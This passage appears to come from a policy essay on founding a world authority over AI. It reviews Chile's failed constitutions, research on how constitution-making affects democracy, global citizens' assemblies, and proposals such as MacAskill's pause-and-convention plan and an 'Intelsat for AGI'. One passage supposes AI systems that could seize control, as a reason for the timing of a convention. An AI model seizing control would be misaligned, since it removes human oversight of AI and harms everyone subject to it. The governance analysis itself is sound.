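Chile's parties then tried a more controlled process. They agreed on twelve principles, appointed a committee of jurists to check that the text followed them, and had Congress choose 24 experts, who agreed on a first draft almost unanimously. An elected council could revise the draft, and its right-wing majority rewrote much of it. On 17 December 2023 voters rejected that text too, by 56% to 44%. The old constitution, much amended, stayed in force.

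| | Convention, 2021–22 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected members | 155 | 51 |
| Votes needed to pass an article | 104 (two-thirds) | 31 (three-fifths) |
| Votes needed to block an article | 52 | 21 |
| Seats won by the weaker side | 37 (the right) | 16 (the left) |
| Voters against the text | 62% | 56% |

Parties usually adopt a supermajority rule so that rivals have to compromise. The rule did not force compromise in either of Chile's attempts to write a new constitution, because the weaker side had too few seats to block anything. South Africa's two-thirds rule forced the ANC to bargain, but only because the party was 15 seats short of two-thirds.

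Elster's account of downstream constraints predicts that members who know voters can reject their text will moderate it. The convention's members misjudged the voters badly, but they had some excuse. Only about 43% of the electorate had voted in the convention election, while voting in the referendum was compulsory and turnout was about 86%, so about half of the referendum voters had not voted in the convention election. The council's right-wing majority made the same mistake without that excuse, since it had been elected under compulsory voting.

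### Counting constitutions

In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) collected information on how 460 of the 806 national constitutions written between 1789 and 2005 came about. They wanted to test the suspicion that drafters favour their own institutions, which led Elster to advise against letting legislatures write constitutions. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on the powers it gave parliament. Constitutions written by specially elected assemblies averaged 0.38, and those written by ordinary legislatures 0.37. Only those written in processes dominated by the executive were clearly different, at 0.30. Presidents, but not legislatures, seem to favour their own institutions.

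Ginsburg and colleagues also found that constitutions approved by referendum were more likely to contain nearly every kind of right, as well as universal suffrage and a secret ballot. They did not claim that referendums cause this. If leading politicians have privately agreed to democratise, that agreement may lead them to choose both a referendum and a generous list of rights. The review also covers research on Uganda, which found that people who had taken part in a very open process were no more likely to support the constitution than people who had not.

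A few years later the legal scholar Donald Horowitz said there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that popular participation makes constitutions more durable or democratic. In *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi looked for such evidence in 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They scored the drafting, debate and ratification of each constitution separately, giving a stage 0 if the leadership controlled it, 1 if it was mixed and 2 if the public had a real influence. They then compared the total, from 0 to 6, with later scores on Polity, an index from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), controlling for factors such as income, foreign aid, region and earlier democracy.

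Each additional point on the participation scale was associated with a gain of about 1.2 Polity points in the first three years and 1.7 in the next three. When the study analyzed the stages separately, openness in drafting was associated with gains of 2.2 and 3.2 points over the same periods, while the estimates for debate and ratification were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study concluded that a referendum at the end cannot make up for excluding the public at the start.

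This result is more fragile than its summary suggests. Because of missing data, the regressions use at most 78 constitutions, and only 17 in the whole dataset had open drafting. With its margin of error, the estimate of 2.2 ranges from about 0.2 to 4.3. On the second democracy index that Eisenstadt and colleagues used, ratification does have a significant effect eight to ten years later. Countries already becoming democratic may also choose open processes. To address this problem, Eisenstadt and colleagues used general strikes before the drafting as a source of variation in participation, assuming that strikes affect later democracy only through the constitution-making. That is hard to believe, since a union movement able to stop a country could press its government for democracy in other ways.

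### Rival elites or ordinary citizens

Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer credit politicians. When no party can pass a constitution alone, each has to plan for being in opposition, so they all want strong courts, protected rights and limits on the executive. Afterwards the same parties have the organisation and the motive to resist a government that breaks the rules. Ordinary citizens are usually too divided to do this without leaders.

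They tested the idea on 131 constitutions from 1900 to 2015, all adopted or mainly in force under democracy. They counted rivals as having to agree if the text needed the consent of at least two independent parties, as it did in 71 cases. They then compared liberal democracy in the ten years before and after each process, using an index from 0 to 1 that covers civil liberties, courts and checks on the executive. Where rivals had to agree, the index rose on average from 0.23 to 0.50. Elsewhere it rose from 0.21 to 0.32, a gain about 0.16 smaller.

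With controls for the period, the age of the democracy and population, the extra gain falls to about 0.10, and adding income lowers it to 0.08, which is on the edge of statistical significance. The gain also fades and is clear for only the first four to six years, depending on the controls, perhaps because one party has often become dominant by then. Public consultation and referendums had no reliable effect. The version published in 2021 by Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer makes the same argument, also emphasizing the short term.

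Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer's method controls for fixed differences between countries but leaves a difficulty that Chile illustrates. Rivals have to agree on a text when power is already divided between them, and that division may protect liberty whatever the constitution says. They treat the agreement and the division of power behind it as belonging together, but a convener can choose only the voting rule, not the strength of the parties. The sample is also biased, because it includes constitutions written by dictatorships only if they later spent most of their life under democracy.

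Much of the apparent disagreement over who has to be involved in the drafting comes from definitions. Eisenstadt and colleagues count drafting as open if the drafters were freely and fairly elected, even if the public did nothing more. Specially elected bodies account for about ten of their 17 open cases. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer treat elected drafters as politicians and count a freely elected assembly with several strong parties as elite agreement. The two teams can therefore interpret some of the same evidence differently, as support for either participation or bargaining.

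In other cases the two teams really do disagree. One team treats the drafting of Ecuador's 2008 constitution as open because indigenous groups contributed so much, while the other lists Ecuador among the countries where the executive or a single party controlled the drafting body. Rafael Correa, the president at the time, later weakened the checks on his own office, which fits the second reading better.

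Two members of the first team later moved closer to their critics' position. In *Being There Is Half the Battle*, Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019) studied 195 constitutions and separated public participation from the inclusion of groups. When they considered both, only inclusion mattered. Tunisia in 2014 and Colombia in 1991 had little participation by their count, but included the main groups and became more democratic. The two teams disagree about Colombia, where Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer see consultation and popular votes as well as a bargain among politicians. Tunisia's gain did not last, because its president suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution a year later.

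The findings are therefore mostly compatible. Both teams think the drafting matters most, and neither finds much reliable benefit from a referendum at the end. Researchers still dispute whether public input adds anything once the main rivals have to agree. The estimates for consultation are close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. South Africa can't settle the question because it had both a bargain among rivals and wide consultation, and researchers on both sides cite it.

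### From one country to the world

These datasets contain only adopted constitutions, so Iceland's draft and the two Chilean ones are missing. The studies therefore offer some evidence about what makes an adopted constitution work better, but not about what gets a text adopted, which would be the greater difficulty for a world convention.

The outcomes studied also differ from what a world convention would have to achieve. Researchers measured how democratic states became when they already had police, taxes and populations used to obeying them. No study covers a convention that had to create that obedience. South Africa's court could rely on a government that accepted its rulings, whereas the United States is now imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

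Agreement among rivals may carry over best to the world level, because it depends more on the balance of power than on a shared identity. But parties in one country have to live under the same government whatever happens, while states can stay out of a world government. Two independent parties were also enough for a constitution to count as a plural agreement, so a deal between the United States and China would meet that test even if it left out most of humanity.

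Participation is harder to scale up. Iceland's council received about one comment for every ninety inhabitants. At the same rate, a world convention would receive about ninety million comments in hundreds of languages, and its members would depend on whoever sorted and summarised them.

The benefit of agreement among rivals lasted only a few years, even where losers could object through elections and courts. A world authority would probably need its founding bargain to last much longer, although the balance of power between states also shifts. Countries can recover from mistakes. Chileans rejected two proposed constitutions in sixteen months, and their existing one stayed in force.

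## Global citizens' assemblies, 2021 to 2026

A world convention could hardly read ninety million comments, but it could hear from a sample of ordinary people chosen by lottery. Since 2021 campaigners have twice used a lottery to choose about a hundred people from around the world, paid them to study a problem together online, and sent their recommendations to the United Nations' annual climate conferences. Both assemblies could only give advice. Neither tried to found a new authority, and no global citizens' assembly has founded one.

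### Drawing a hundred people from eight billion

Nobody keeps a register of the world's inhabitants, so organisers cannot pick names at random. They pick places first and then look for people there. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, describe how this worked in 2021:

1. An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, favouring places where more people live. A cap kept the most populous countries from getting too many. The organisers put the code online and streamed the draw in July 2021.
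2. The organisers looked for a "community host" near each point, usually a local civil society group. They advertised, asked their contacts and made cold calls.
3. Each host was to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, most of whom thought climate change an emergency and some of whom did not. The pool reached 675 people, so some hosts must have found more than six.
4. A second lottery took one candidate from each place, so that the hundred together would match the world's population in sex, age, schooling and opinion on climate change.

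The match was close on everything the organisers measured, except that people with a long education were somewhat overrepresented.

| | World target | Members in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never went to school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Think climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
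| Do not think so | 33.1% | 32% |

The age targets cover only people aged 15 and over, which leaves out about a quarter of humanity.

The third step was weak because several hosts recruited friends, colleagues or relatives of people they knew, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate. Many hosts could not knock on doors because of Covid lockdowns. One host in a Latin American city thought it dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite random people to a political event.

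The second lottery can't correct the bias towards people who already know activists, because it balances only the traits that organisers record. Suppose one person in ten has links to a campaign group, but half the candidates do. A draw that balances age, sex and schooling will still produce an assembly in which about half the members have such links. Curato and colleagues are less concerned, noting that in a close-knit community everybody knows everybody, and they ask whether a good lottery has to be impersonal. That seems reasonable for a village, but it doesn't help with the bias.

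### What a hundred seats can represent

In a global assembly of a hundred members, each member represents about 80 million people. Only about twenty countries have that many inhabitants, so most countries can expect to have no member. In 2021 the hundred members came from 49 countries and territories, with 18 each from China and India and five from the United States. Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, each with roughly 100 million people or more, had none.

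Chance matters a great deal at this size. If organisers drew all the points independently and in proportion to population, a country with a share *p* of the world's people would end up without a member with probability

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

Japan had about 1.6% of the world's population in 2021, so a random draw of 100 people from around the world would have a 20% chance of including no one from Japan. For Iceland the chance is over 99%. A strictly proportional assembly would need more than 20,000 members before Iceland could expect one seat.

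The draw also missed the Bahamas, Haiti and the Pacific islands, some of the places that climate change threatens most. Curato and colleagues suggest giving the most affected communities a better chance of selection than their population alone would give them. An assembly that did this could no longer claim that everyone has an equal chance, and somebody would have to decide who is most affected. Sea level is at least a rough guide for climate change, but the decision would be much more contentious for AI.

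A small sample also makes votes imprecise. If 60 of 100 randomly drawn members support a proposal, the usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. If everyone on Earth went through the same sessions, support might be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real margin is wider because the hosts did not recruit at random.

### The 2021 assembly on the climate

The first Global Assembly met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Members considered how humanity can address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way. They did most of their work in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. The full assembly met on Saturdays at noon Universal Time.

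Members began on 7 October and approved a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth by majority vote at the end of the month, just before COP26, the 2021 climate conference, opened in Glasgow. They watched the conference online, then met again in December to review what governments had done and amend the declaration.

Curato and colleagues interviewed 48 people involved in the project, surveyed members before, during and after, and observed sessions. They call themselves external because none of them took design decisions, but they had ties to it. Nicole Curato chaired one of its advisory committees, her research centre in Canberra was a founding partner, and another evaluator had taken notes in a group. Such a team is likely to be lenient, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. However, they chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so their report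 may overstate how much problems such as power cuts affected the average member.

Every member the team interviewed described some personal growth, and members also said in the surveys that they understood the subject better. Most of those interviewed had already experienced severe effects of climate change. Many could identify the causes of floods, droughts and forest fires, but some had not linked their own experience to the topics the assembly discussed.

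Members did much less deliberating. They compared the assembly to a classroom, and several facilitators behaved like teachers. These facilitators asked each person in turn for an answer, and sometimes read the information booklet aloud because members had not had time to prepare. Some offered their own interpretation of the evidence. Experts mostly appeared in recorded videos, and members could question two of them only once, in a plenary session. People in this position can absorb information, but they rarely challenge experts or one another, and those challenges are supposed to distinguish a citizens' assembly from a course.

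Language made this worse, because members who did not speak English, the common language, relied on their host or a translator, and the quality of translation varied. An objection might reach the group as a vaguer remark, or not at all. Members were most engaged when they made videos or songs about their own experience, which suggests they had more to say than the discussions drew out.

### Opinions that disappeared

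When they were recruited, 32 of the 100 members said that climate change was not a global crisis. But Curato and colleagues coded the small-group discussions and found no climate denial. Most members wanted fairer and faster action within existing economic and political systems. The discussions also contained no radical criticism of capitalism and little talk of adapting to a hotter climate, although adaptation matters most in poor countries.

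The sceptics may have changed their minds after seeing the evidence, as a citizens' assembly is meant to allow. Some may never have been sceptics, because many members said they had known too little to answer the recruitment question properly. But the question put to the assembly presupposed a crisis, so anyone who doubted it would have had to reject the task in front of the facilitator paid to run it.

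Curato and colleagues think the framing explains part of the pattern. A committee of nine experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the reading. It concentrated on what governments could do within five years, which pushed aside proposals to shrink the economy, and it paid more attention to cutting emissions than to adaptation. The opinions missing from the committee's meetings were largely the same as those missing from the members' discussions. This is only a correlation, as the team admits, but a similar effect would be a serious fault in an assembly choosing between designs for a world authority, because the people who selected the evidence would have made much of the choice.

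### A small effect on COP26

The organisers wanted to bring ordinary people's views into the climate negotiations, and Curato and colleagues credit them with establishing the assembly as a "potential player" there. They also say the assembly showed how hard it is to influence negotiations and policy. On 20 November, a week after the conference ended, members watched two talks on how their declaration differed from the Glasgow Climate Pact, the agreement governments had reached, and two more on the failure of COP26.

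The timing left little room for anything else, because governments settle most of their positions before a conference opens, and the declaration was barely finished by then. No government had promised to respond to it either. In Elster's terms, the organisers controlled every upstream constraint, and the usual downstream constraint was missing because nobody would vote on the text.

### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

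The Iswe Foundation, a charity that promotes citizens' assemblies, launched the next attempt, which had government backing, in New York in September 2024 with about forty partner organisations. Its press release claimed that Brazil, which was to host the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, planned to put the assembly "at the heart of COP30" (*Global Citizens' Assembly for People and Planet*, 2024). But the members first met two months after COP30 ended. According to the event listing *People in the Lead*, Brazil planned to inaugurate a permanent assembly at COP30 and invite it to report to the next conference, COP31 in Turkey.

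The 2026 assembly had 105 members from 60 countries and territories, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, so at least 133 of the UN's 193 member states had nobody in it. Recruitment followed the pattern of 2021, with a lottery of locations, local hosts and a final selection in early January. *Climate and food from a global perspective*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy, lists 14 online sessions of three hours each between 17 January and 14 March. The total of 42 hours matches the organisers' figure and is about 40% less than members had in 2021.

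Members worked in groups arranged by time zone. They began with their own experience and expert briefings, then used scenarios to explore what they wanted from food systems, and finally weighed ways to achieve it, considering who would lose from each. Local hosts again translated and helped with the technology, and the organisers paid members for their time.

Some of this answers criticisms of the first assembly. The question was what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so a member could defend the present system without rejecting the task. It covered the impacts of climate change as well as its causes, so members could discuss adaptation. It is harder to judge whether members argued with one another more than in 2021, because the published descriptions come mainly from the organisers and from groups that campaign for such assemblies.

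The lottery may still favour people with connections. One member the organisers profile is Abraham Jayariyu, a leader of the Wayúu people in Colombia. A random draw will sometimes pick a leader, so this one case proves little, but he is also the kind of person a local group would think of first.

### How strongly members supported the 22 calls

The members produced 22 "Calls to Action". In Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, the organisers say that members questioned and challenged one another "until they reached consensus", but also that the process does not aim at forced consensus. The Orbital's *Rethinking How We Feed the World*, a short summary on a website about planetary governance, reports at least 70% agreement that food systems need reform and that changes in individual behaviour are not enough, but gives no source for the figure.

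If 70% is right, as many as 31 of the 105 members may have disagreed or abstained. A 70% vote is a solid majority but not what most people mean by consensus. A vote at the end also does not show whether members changed their minds. Measuring that requires asking members the same questions before the first session and after the last, and ideally asking people who did not attend as well, because opinions also change with the news. Until such figures are public, the 22 calls are better evidence of what this group could agree on than of how deliberation changed its views.

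### What COP31 did with them

The organisers hoped the assembly would "help shape the decisions the world will take in 2026", as Global Citizens' Assembly put it. At COP31 in Antalya that November, at least 32 countries rejected the hosts' draft of the general agreement after nearly 50 hours of overtime, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the talks on agriculture and food security broke down for the second year in a row. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) attributes the collapse to disputes over fossil fuels and money, which a citizens' assembly on food could hardly have settled.

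There is no sign that COP31 took up any of the assembly's 22 calls. Governments agreed on 36 separate items. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* describes the main ones, such as new rules for a fund that pays for adaptation, and none of them concerns the assembly. Food campaigners came closest to a success with a reference to agroecology, or farming on ecological principles, in a decision about workers affected by the move away from fossil fuels. Nothing connects that reference to the assembly, and advocates of agroecology had other ways to lobby for it.

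Part of the trouble was that Brazil had promised the assembly it could report to a conference that Turkey would chair and where Australia would lead the negotiations, and neither country had made the same commitment. Even a sympathetic host could not have delivered much, because climate conferences decide by consensus and any determined group of countries can block a text. A convention on AI would run a similar risk if its sponsor expected to leave office before it finished.

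### Citizens deliberating about AI

Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* names AI governance as one of the subjects the assembly model should cover next. People have already deliberated about AI on a smaller scale. In October 2023, Meta and a Stanford University laboratory asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. In early 2024, the Belgian government asked sixty randomly selected residents what the European Union should do about AI. Meta could ignore its participants' advice, and the Belgian panel gave its advice to politicians.

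An options paper that the British campaign group Connected by Data published in 2024 set out five designs for doing this globally:

- A panel of citizens reviews the results of international AI summits and scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly meets on AI alone.
- Organisers hold linked dialogues in many countries and combine the results.
- Large numbers of people contribute online, and software groups their views.
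- Assemblies on other subjects add questions about AI.

The first design would give members a fixed place in decision-makers' calendar, which the 2021 assembly lacked, but would limit them to reacting to what officials and scientists had already written. The second is closest to the assemblies of 2021 and 2026 and would give members the most freedom to set their own priorities. The online design would reach far more people, but whoever builds the software would decide which views count as similar. None of the five designs includes a step that turns members' conclusions into rules.

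In July 2026 a white paper proposed a permanent "citizens' track" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside the discussions among governments. Its casebook describes more than 80 participatory processes, which is good evidence that organisers know how to run them. If these processes only produced advice, though, they would be little guide to running one with authority to make decisions. The proposal is also modest, because the Dialogue has no power to regulate anyone. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 as a forum where governments and others exchange views.

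### Whose mandate, and whose agenda

The most common objection is that nobody chose the members to speak for the world. The organisers of the 2021 assembly accepted this, since they defined members as representing only themselves. John Dryzek, a political theorist who was among the first to propose a global citizens' assembly, replies in a foreword to the evaluation that critics should compare it with the alternatives. He argues that the UN's public consultations on its development goals were haphazard and had little effect, and that campaign groups from rich countries dominate most other channels. This is a convincing defence of an advisory body, because a government loses nothing by hearing advice it dislikes.

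Another reply is that the public trusts randomly chosen people more than politicians. This claim appears on the website of Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, in a summary of a Global Assembly report. But the experience behind it comes mostly from national assemblies, whose members share a country with the people who judge them. A Brazilian who trusts a hundred Brazilians drawn by lot might not accept a ruling from an assembly with three Brazilian members and 36 from China and India.

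In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. The assembly's 99 members did not need a mandate of their own, because parliament and the voters supplied it. A global assembly has no parliament that could call a referendum on its proposals and no electorate to vote in one.

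Critics also say that the people who organise and fund an assembly set its agenda. In 2021 ten people from the founding organisations ran the project, and the topics their experts chose seem to have shaped what members discussed. In 2026 the Iswe Foundation convened the partners, as Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance* shows, and the topic partly reflected Brazil's position as a major food producer. Curato and colleagues recommend letting members and local organisers help decide what future assemblies discuss. That would help, though somebody would still have to recruit the members and hire the experts. The objection is stronger for assemblies on AI, because the organisations with the most money and technical knowledge are often companies that members might want to restrain.

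The organisers defend the small number of members by saying that they want meaningful discussion, not mass participation, and that a small group with the right mix of people can still reflect the world's diversity. They are right that eight people can hold a discussion more easily than eight thousand, but this defence also depends on the assembly having no power. If members could approve a world authority over AI, 51 votes out of 100 would decide it, and every government would know that. Eighteen of the 100 members might live in China, where a local group watched by the government would have found the candidates. Hosts already had trouble in authoritarian countries in 2021, when the outcome bound nobody. If the outcome were binding, hosts would face far more pressure, and members would face far more bribes and threats.

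### The case for starting locally

Stefaan Verhulst, who co-founded a research centre on governance at New York University, and Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext, both support public deliberation but argue for local assemblies instead of a single global one. The record of 2021 partly supports their position. In a town, members can meet in person and speak their own language, organisers can often draw names from a list of residents, and the council that asked for advice can act on it within months. People also know how an AI system affects their own school or hospital, while few know anything about how frontier models are trained.

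The main difficulty with relying on local assemblies is that a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI. A town in Kenya can decide whether its clinics use such a system, but it cannot make a developer in California stop training the next one. To have that effect, its conclusions would have to reach a body with power over such developers, which for now means mostly the American and Chinese governments.

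The organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly say they want to connect local and global assemblies. After the 2026 assembly, one of its members, Anna Mbabazi, organised a discussion in her village in Uganda. If hundreds of local assemblies reported to a global one, each member would bring the views of more people than a host could recruit. But someone would have to condense hundreds of reports into a text that a hundred people could discuss, and those editors would have much of the influence that the expert committee had in 2021.

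## Proposals for a convention on advanced AI, 2025 to 2026

Local assemblies have no power over AI developers, so most recent proposals start with the governments that do. In these proposals, "convention" can mean a meeting of delegates or a treaty, but it hardly ever means an assembly that could claim to speak for humanity.

### MacAskill's one-month convention

William MacAskill wants governments to meet just before AI progress becomes too fast for ordinary politics. His plan for Forethought has four steps:

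1. Governments define in advance a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Tests of AI ability, figures on AI investment and economic statistics serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts decides whether the world has crossed it.
2. The United States promises beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel says so.
3. During that month the United States holds a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or commit similar acts of aggression.
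4. The delegates draft a set of treaties on matters that have little or no regulation.

The treaties would cover far more than AI itself. MacAskill's examples include limits on further AI development, spending on safety, who may possess superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and the rights of digital beings. Other treaties would cover resources that would suddenly become valuable, such as sunlight in space and fusion fuel in the oceans. He also wants measures to protect democracy and people's incomes once machines can replace soldiers, police officers and workers.

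Foreign delegates would "provide input", but MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as he thinks it did with the UN Charter. He presents these ideas as work in progress and does not currently plan to pursue this line of research. He doesn't specify, for example, who would appoint the experts, although they would in effect decide when the convention meets.

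### Why he would wait for a threshold

MacAskill's proposal requires the threshold to fall within a narrow window. It must come before AI systems could seize control, and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer threaten it by stealing its model weights, withholding essential equipment or, in the extreme, using nuclear weapons. But it must come late enough for politicians to see an intelligence explosion approaching, and for AI systems to help the delegates with their work.

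He chose that moment partly because AI progress is gradual, and an official declaration would give politicians and campaigners an event to respond to. He also argues that extra time to think is most useful just before things speed up. Research groups would have a reason to prepare drafts if they knew a convention was coming, and governments could extend the pause if a month proved too short. AI researchers might help enforce the plan by forming a union whose members would stop work after the threshold unless the United States kept its promise.

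His strongest critics on timing want to stop much earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, so governments should set cautious limits well in advance. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which would require far more intrusive inspection.

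The signs would probably become clearer as an intelligence explosion approached, as MacAskill expects. But an expert panel could still be a few months late, and there might be only a few months in which to act.

A reader who commented on the proposal worried that an intelligence explosion might never come, and that governments waiting for one could neglect dangers that build up slowly. The reader also worried that the panel might announce an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, when nothing unusual was happening. Finally, the reader pointed out that some countries might make larger concessions in advance because they expected never to have to honour them. That could be an advantage of early promises, as long as the countries kept them.

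### American incentives, speed and lead time

The most obvious objection is that the leading country has little reason to stop. President Trump took roughly this position in September 2026, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal the weights, cut off supplies or attack first. He also thinks political leaders would be uneasy about an explosion because it might displace them from the top. And he doubts that leaders act only on national self-interest, especially when the loss would be small beside enormous gains. These replies depend on leaders believing that an explosion is close, because otherwise they will see only what they would lose by pausing.

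The plan also depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion, and suits one that takes many months or a few years. If it took only days or weeks, the delegates would meet too late. MacAskill thinks such a fast explosion is very unlikely, but suggests that governments could agree beforehand to pause automatically at the threshold. If progress were much slower, ordinary politics could cope, and he sees little harm in holding the convention anyway.

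MacAskill concedes that the plan also fails if the leader is less than about a month ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a one-month pause would use up about a sixth of the American lead. MacAskill says governments could extend the pause if they needed more time, but extending it to six months would use up the whole lead unless China had paused too.

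Rivals would also have another month to steal the weights. MacAskill expects them to gain more from taking part in the convention than from theft. That is more plausible if delegates have real influence over the treaties than if they only provide input, so the concession he makes to win American support weakens this argument.

He also lists the objection that a country about to hold all the power could ignore whatever it had signed, and answers it only briefly.

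### Ten subjects in thirty days

MacAskill lists ten subjects for a treaty, the last being any issues not yet identified. In a month, delegates would have about three days for each. Most earlier conventions spent much longer on a single text. The San Francisco conference took two months, even though the great powers arrived with a finished draft.

MacAskill points out that drafters of national constitutions often do most of the work before the convention opens, and he expects the same of this one. He also defends covering all the subjects in one meeting because they would become urgent together and affect one another. The risk is that delegates trade concessions on one subject for gains on another, as the negotiators on the law of the sea did for nine years.

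He finds narrow treaties more encouraging than the League of Nations or the UN, and names the agreements on nuclear proliferation, the ozone layer, chemical weapons and world trade. These worked better, but none came quickly. The fastest, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, took about nine months of formal talks and built on a convention governments had already signed. The trade agreement took more than seven years.

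The larger gap is that the proposal leaves out ratification. Delegates could sign the treaties on the thirtieth day, but AI development would then resume while governments, and the US Senate, decided whether to ratify them. Governments could promise to apply the treaties provisionally or keep the pause until enough states had ratified, but either step would require much more of the United States than a one-month pause.

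### What follows if the first AGI project governs the world

In related work, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argue that if the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, its founders should design it with that in mind. Forethought presents the conclusions as weakly held, and as reasons to favour certain features, not a complete case for them.

A government should lead the project, because company boards have no experience of holding political power, and a chief executive with an AGI loyal to him could become a dictator. Several governments should share control, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could resist. Countries outside the project should get large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty, since otherwise they might steal the AGI's weights or attack.

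MacAskill and Hadshar want a coalition of democracies to run the project instead of the whole world. They give three reasons:

- The United States would not give up that much power, and pressing it to do so might lead it to go ahead alone.
- Global democracy would add fairly little moral diversity. A coalition already represents hundreds of millions of people, and including all eight billion multiplies that by about ten. Moving from one dictator to a hundred million people multiplies it by a hundred million.
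- Global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the armed forces run their own country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31% did.

The argument from feasibility is the best of these. It is a reason not to demand global democracy if doing so would mean getting nothing, but it does not show that a coalition would be better than global democracy.

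The argument from numbers is weaker because it treats representation mainly as a way to collect different moral views, when people also want it to protect their interests. A coalition may include most of the world's moral views and still divide the gains from AI in favour of its own members. The method of counting also implies, oddly, that replacing a dictator with a council of a thousand people is a greater improvement than extending the vote from the coalition to all of humanity.

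The survey figures support less than they seem to. Someone who thinks a strong leader would be a good way to govern may think democracy is better still. The question was also about people's own countries, and a Nigerian who would accept a strong leader in Abuja might object fiercely to one in Washington. If the 64% counts every person equally, a few very populous countries could account for most of it. Even if all those people voted for a world strongman, an ordinary constitutional requirement for a two-thirds majority would stop them. Almost a third of people in the favoured countries gave the same answer, which suggests that a coalition would need such safeguards too.

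### Fixed and weighted votes

If each person had one vote, a country could gain power after AGI by increasing its population, whether through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot childcare. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore fix each country's voting share in advance. They also reject one vote per country, because people in small countries would have far more influence than Americans. They say that in around 100 countries a person would have at least a hundred times an American's voting power, though among UN members the number of such countries is nearer 60. They admit that fixed shares could also become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

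In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Members of this "Intelsat for AGI" would buy shares and vote according to how many they held.

| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together | 15% |
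| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The nine founding countries contain about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. An American would have roughly four times the voting weight of a person in one of the other eight. MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international check on the United States. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

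A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States, with 52 points, would usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States might reach that alone too, because only governments may vote, and companies could buy many of the shares on sale, which would then carry no votes. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, and other governments bought no more than 11 of the 23 points on sale, at most 78 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be at least two-thirds of them.

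The real check would then be a separate requirement that two-thirds of the founding members also agree, so the United States would need the support of five other founders. MacAskill includes this rule in his main proposal, but the draft treaty in his appendix mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Any treaty based on the draft should restore the rule. He also proposes physical checks, under which founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights and could shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

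### An interim arrangement with an end date

MacAskill and Hadshar do not think anyone can design a good world government now, so they want the founders to treat their rules as temporary. The draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

This follows the precedent of Intelsat, whose interim rules of 1964 gave the United States a majority of the votes until a permanent agreement ended that majority in 1973. The United States could accept losing its majority because a satellite network is worth more when other countries use it and pay for it. The leader of an AGI project may need other countries much less by the time it has to renegotiate.

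A promised review is also easy to postpone, as supporters of Article 109 of the UN Charter have found. The Charter stayed in force whether or not the review conference met, so states that liked the existing rules could wait. MacAskill's draft has the same weakness because it sets a date but no consequence for missing it. An interim treaty would be more believable if the project's authority, or at least the American majority, lapsed on that date unless members had agreed on something else.

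### Halting superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop building towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their agreement would start with the United States and China as the first members of its governing Executive Council. The Council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly, though other states with power over AI could join.

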